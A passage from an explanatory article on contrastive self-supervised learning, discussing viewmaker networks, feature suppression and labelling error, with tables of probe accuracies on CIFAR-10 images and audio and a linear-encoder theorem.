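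The encoder trained with SimCLR's colour-shifting augmentations identified the species of 11.2% of the birds in a test collection, and the one trained with learned views identified 8.7%. Colour shifts evidently did not ruin this task, but both encoders were trained only on CIFAR-10, and their accuracy is too low to be strong evidence for or against the colour argument.

### Two tasks in every image

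In their 2022 experiments, Tamkin and colleagues overlaid each CIFAR-10 photograph with a coloured circle, square or triangle, four copies of a handwritten digit, or four copies of a coloured letter. They trained a ResNet-18 with the SimCLR loss, using either the viewmaker or SimCLR's usual augmentations, which they call expert augmentations. One linear probe then predicted the object in the photograph, and another predicted the overlaid item. The figures are averages of three runs, except for those in the first row.

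| Images | Object, learned views (%) | Object, expert views (%) | Drawn item, learned views (%) | Drawn item, expert views (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
| With shapes | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| With letters | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

With digits, the learned views did better on both tasks, by 10.5 points on objects and 7.6 on digits, even though the viewmaker often drew extra strokes over the digits that made them hard to recognise. It also drew squares around the shapes and letter-like marks over the letters.

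The expert views did better in two rows, by 1.7 points on photographs alone and by 2.9 points on recognising objects with letters added. The learned views also didn't eliminate suppression. Adding digits lowered their accuracy on objects by 15 points, compared with 27 for the expert views.

The audio experiment mixed a spoken digit with background noise from a café, machinery or traffic. One kind of expert augmentation masked bands of time and frequency, and the other changed properties such as pitch and speed.

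| Recordings | Task | Learned views (%) | Masked bands (%) | Altered pitch and speed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech only | Digit | 92.4 | 97.0 | 76.7 |
| Background only | Background | 100.0 | 32.6 | 100.0 |
| Both | Digit | 60.8 | 10.1 | 53.6 |
| Both | Background | 97.0 | 47.2 | 43.3 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the digit and 33% on the background. Only the learned views did fairly well on both tasks in the mixture, though their accuracy on speech still fell by almost a third. Masking bands is a poor comparison for the background task, since it did no better than guessing even on recordings without speech. The other set of expert views is more informative, because it identified every background without speech but only 43% in the mixture.

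### Do the digits have to be hidden?

The learned views might help an encoder for some reason unrelated to hiding the digits. Tamkin and colleagues therefore repeated the training but let the viewmaker change only pixels away from the drawn item.

| Images | Object, free viewmaker (%) | Object, blocked viewmaker (%) | Drawn item, free viewmaker (%) | Drawn item, blocked viewmaker (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
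| With shapes | 79.8 | 26.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| With digits | 69.3 | 50.7 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| With letters | 71.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 | 71.8 |

The best evidence for feature dropout comes from the experiment that kept the drawn item intact in every view. Accuracy on the photographs fell sharply, in two cases to about a quarter, while accuracy on the digits rose by only 0.7 points. Letters became harder to recognise, perhaps because their colour, now also intact, suppressed their identity. However, the blocked viewmaker creates an unusually clean shortcut, since even SimCLR's ordinary augmentations distort the drawn items somewhat.

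It is less clear how often the free viewmaker destroys a label. For one image from each dataset, Tamkin and colleagues generated 1,200 learned views and used a classifier to estimate the probability of the correct shape, digit or letter. The probabilities fell into a high group and a low group, as if the viewmaker either preserved the item or removed it. But this classifier had been trained on expert views. When they used a classifier trained on learned views, the probabilities were high throughout. So a network trained on learned views could still recognise some of the digits that seemed destroyed.

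HaoChen and colleagues define labelling error by the mistakes of the best possible classifier. Under that definition, the error in these views may be much smaller than a person would estimate by looking at them.

### Why noise on one feature speeds up the others

The same paper proves the effect for a simple linear encoder. Each item consists of $K$ features, and feature $k$ is a vector $u_k$ of Gaussian numbers. Only one direction in it, $\mu_k$, is related to the other view $v_k$:

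$$v_k\cdot\mu_k=\alpha_k\,(u_k\cdot\mu_k)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is random noise. If $\alpha_k=1$, the two views agree exactly in that direction, and if $\alpha_k=0$, they are unrelated. The encoder has one weight vector $\theta_k$ for each feature and outputs the inner product $\theta_k\cdot u_k$. It has learned the feature when $\theta_k$ points along $\mu_k$, in either sense. For a task that asks for the sign of $u_k\cdot\mu_k$, the best linear classifier has an error equal to the angle between the two directions divided by 180 degrees. A right angle gives 50%, which is guessing, and an angle of 18 degrees gives 10%.

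The features affect each other only through the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the true partner. Each training step pushes every feature in the right direction with a strength roughly proportional to $1-p$. Once the model has learned an easy feature, $p$ is close to 1 and all the other features almost stop improving. Noise on the easy feature makes the partner harder to find, which lowers $p$. If $p$ drops from 0.99 to 0.60, $1-p$ grows from 0.01 to 0.40, and the push on the other features becomes about forty times as strong.

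The theorem formalises this for a single, very small gradient descent step. Adding noise to one feature of one view reduces the expected angle for every other feature the model hasn't yet learned well. This result holds when the model has already learned something about the noisy feature and the weights are small.

Since the theorem covers only one step, Tamkin and colleagues also simulated a whole training run, with one weak feature ($\alpha$ of at most 0.5) and fifty strong ones ($\alpha=1$). They trained for 50 steps without noise and then added noise to all the strong features for another 100 steps. The model consistently learned the weak feature faster than it did without noise, with little harm to its learning of the strong ones. The effect was smaller when they added noise to fewer features or started with fewer strong ones.

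The theorem allows noise of any strength, even enough to make the two views unrelated in the noisy feature, because it concerns only the other features. The noisy feature can keep improving only if the views still agree on it to some extent. This is the condition on feature dropout, which the paper states informally as the label information being "still *sometimes* accessible".

### One known task and many unknown ones

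Chen and colleagues' paper on labelling error seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that classification gets worse when augmented views no longer belong to the original's class, and they recommend weak augmentation. Both conclusions can be right, as an example shows.

Suppose every photograph is stamped with one of ten equally likely handwritten digits, and each view independently hides the digit with some probability. The two views share information about the digit only when both show it.

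| Chance that a view hides the digit | Pairs in which both views show it | Shared information about the digit (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 3.32 |
| 25% | 56% | 1.87 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

If the only task is to tell dogs from ships, the last row is best because the digit is only a distraction, and InfoMin would also remove it completely. If the only task is to read the digit, the first row is best because hiding the digit is a labelling error. If the later task is unknown, both extremes are risky. In the first row the digit may suppress the subject, and in the last row training doesn't encourage the encoder to keep the digit. With a 50% chance of hiding the digit, three quarters of the pairs force the network to use the subject, while the remaining quarter still reward it for reading the digit.

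The probe is then tested on whole photographs, where the digit is visible. Bounds based on labelling error count mistakes on the views, so they guarantee nothing when half the digits are hidden, even though the encoder may have learned to read every digit it can see. Tamkin and colleagues make a related point about the theory of HaoChen and colleagues, which assumes that augmentations very rarely change the label. The encoders in these experiments did well even though the augmentations often changed the label.

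Several results support this reading. The blocked viewmaker shows that never hiding an easy feature is harmful, and the free one shows that an encoder can learn both tasks when the feature is hidden only some of the time. The experiment by Koyama and colleagues, in which most crops missed the digit, suggests that hiding the feature nearly always is harmful too. The labelling-error estimates also fit in one respect, because SimCLR's standard augmentations changed the class more often than cropping alone but gave better features, as one would expect if distorting the colours removes a shortcut.

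The argument about frequency is the least tested. These experiments did not directly vary the probability of hiding a feature from 0 to 1 to find the best value. The distortion budget controls that probability only indirectly, and Tamkin and colleagues propose setting it directly as a next step. They also always put the easy feature on top of the hard one, and their viewmaker mostly attacked the easy one. The experiments therefore don't show how well an encoder would learn a feature that is both hard to read and often missing, such as a dog's breed in small crops.

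The other gap is scale. The two-task experiments use only 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial additions, each with two tasks that the researchers knew in advance. The theory covers only a linear encoder. *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (2023) extends the learned views to images with more than three colour bands and adds a variant that favours diverse views. On speech, the 2020 viewmaker was trained on up to 960 hours of recordings. It beat the hand-designed augmentations at recognising spoken digits and commands but was worse at identifying the speakers in the training collection, with 90.0% accuracy against 95.9%. Learned augmentations still favour some tasks over others, and the distortion budget doesn't control which.
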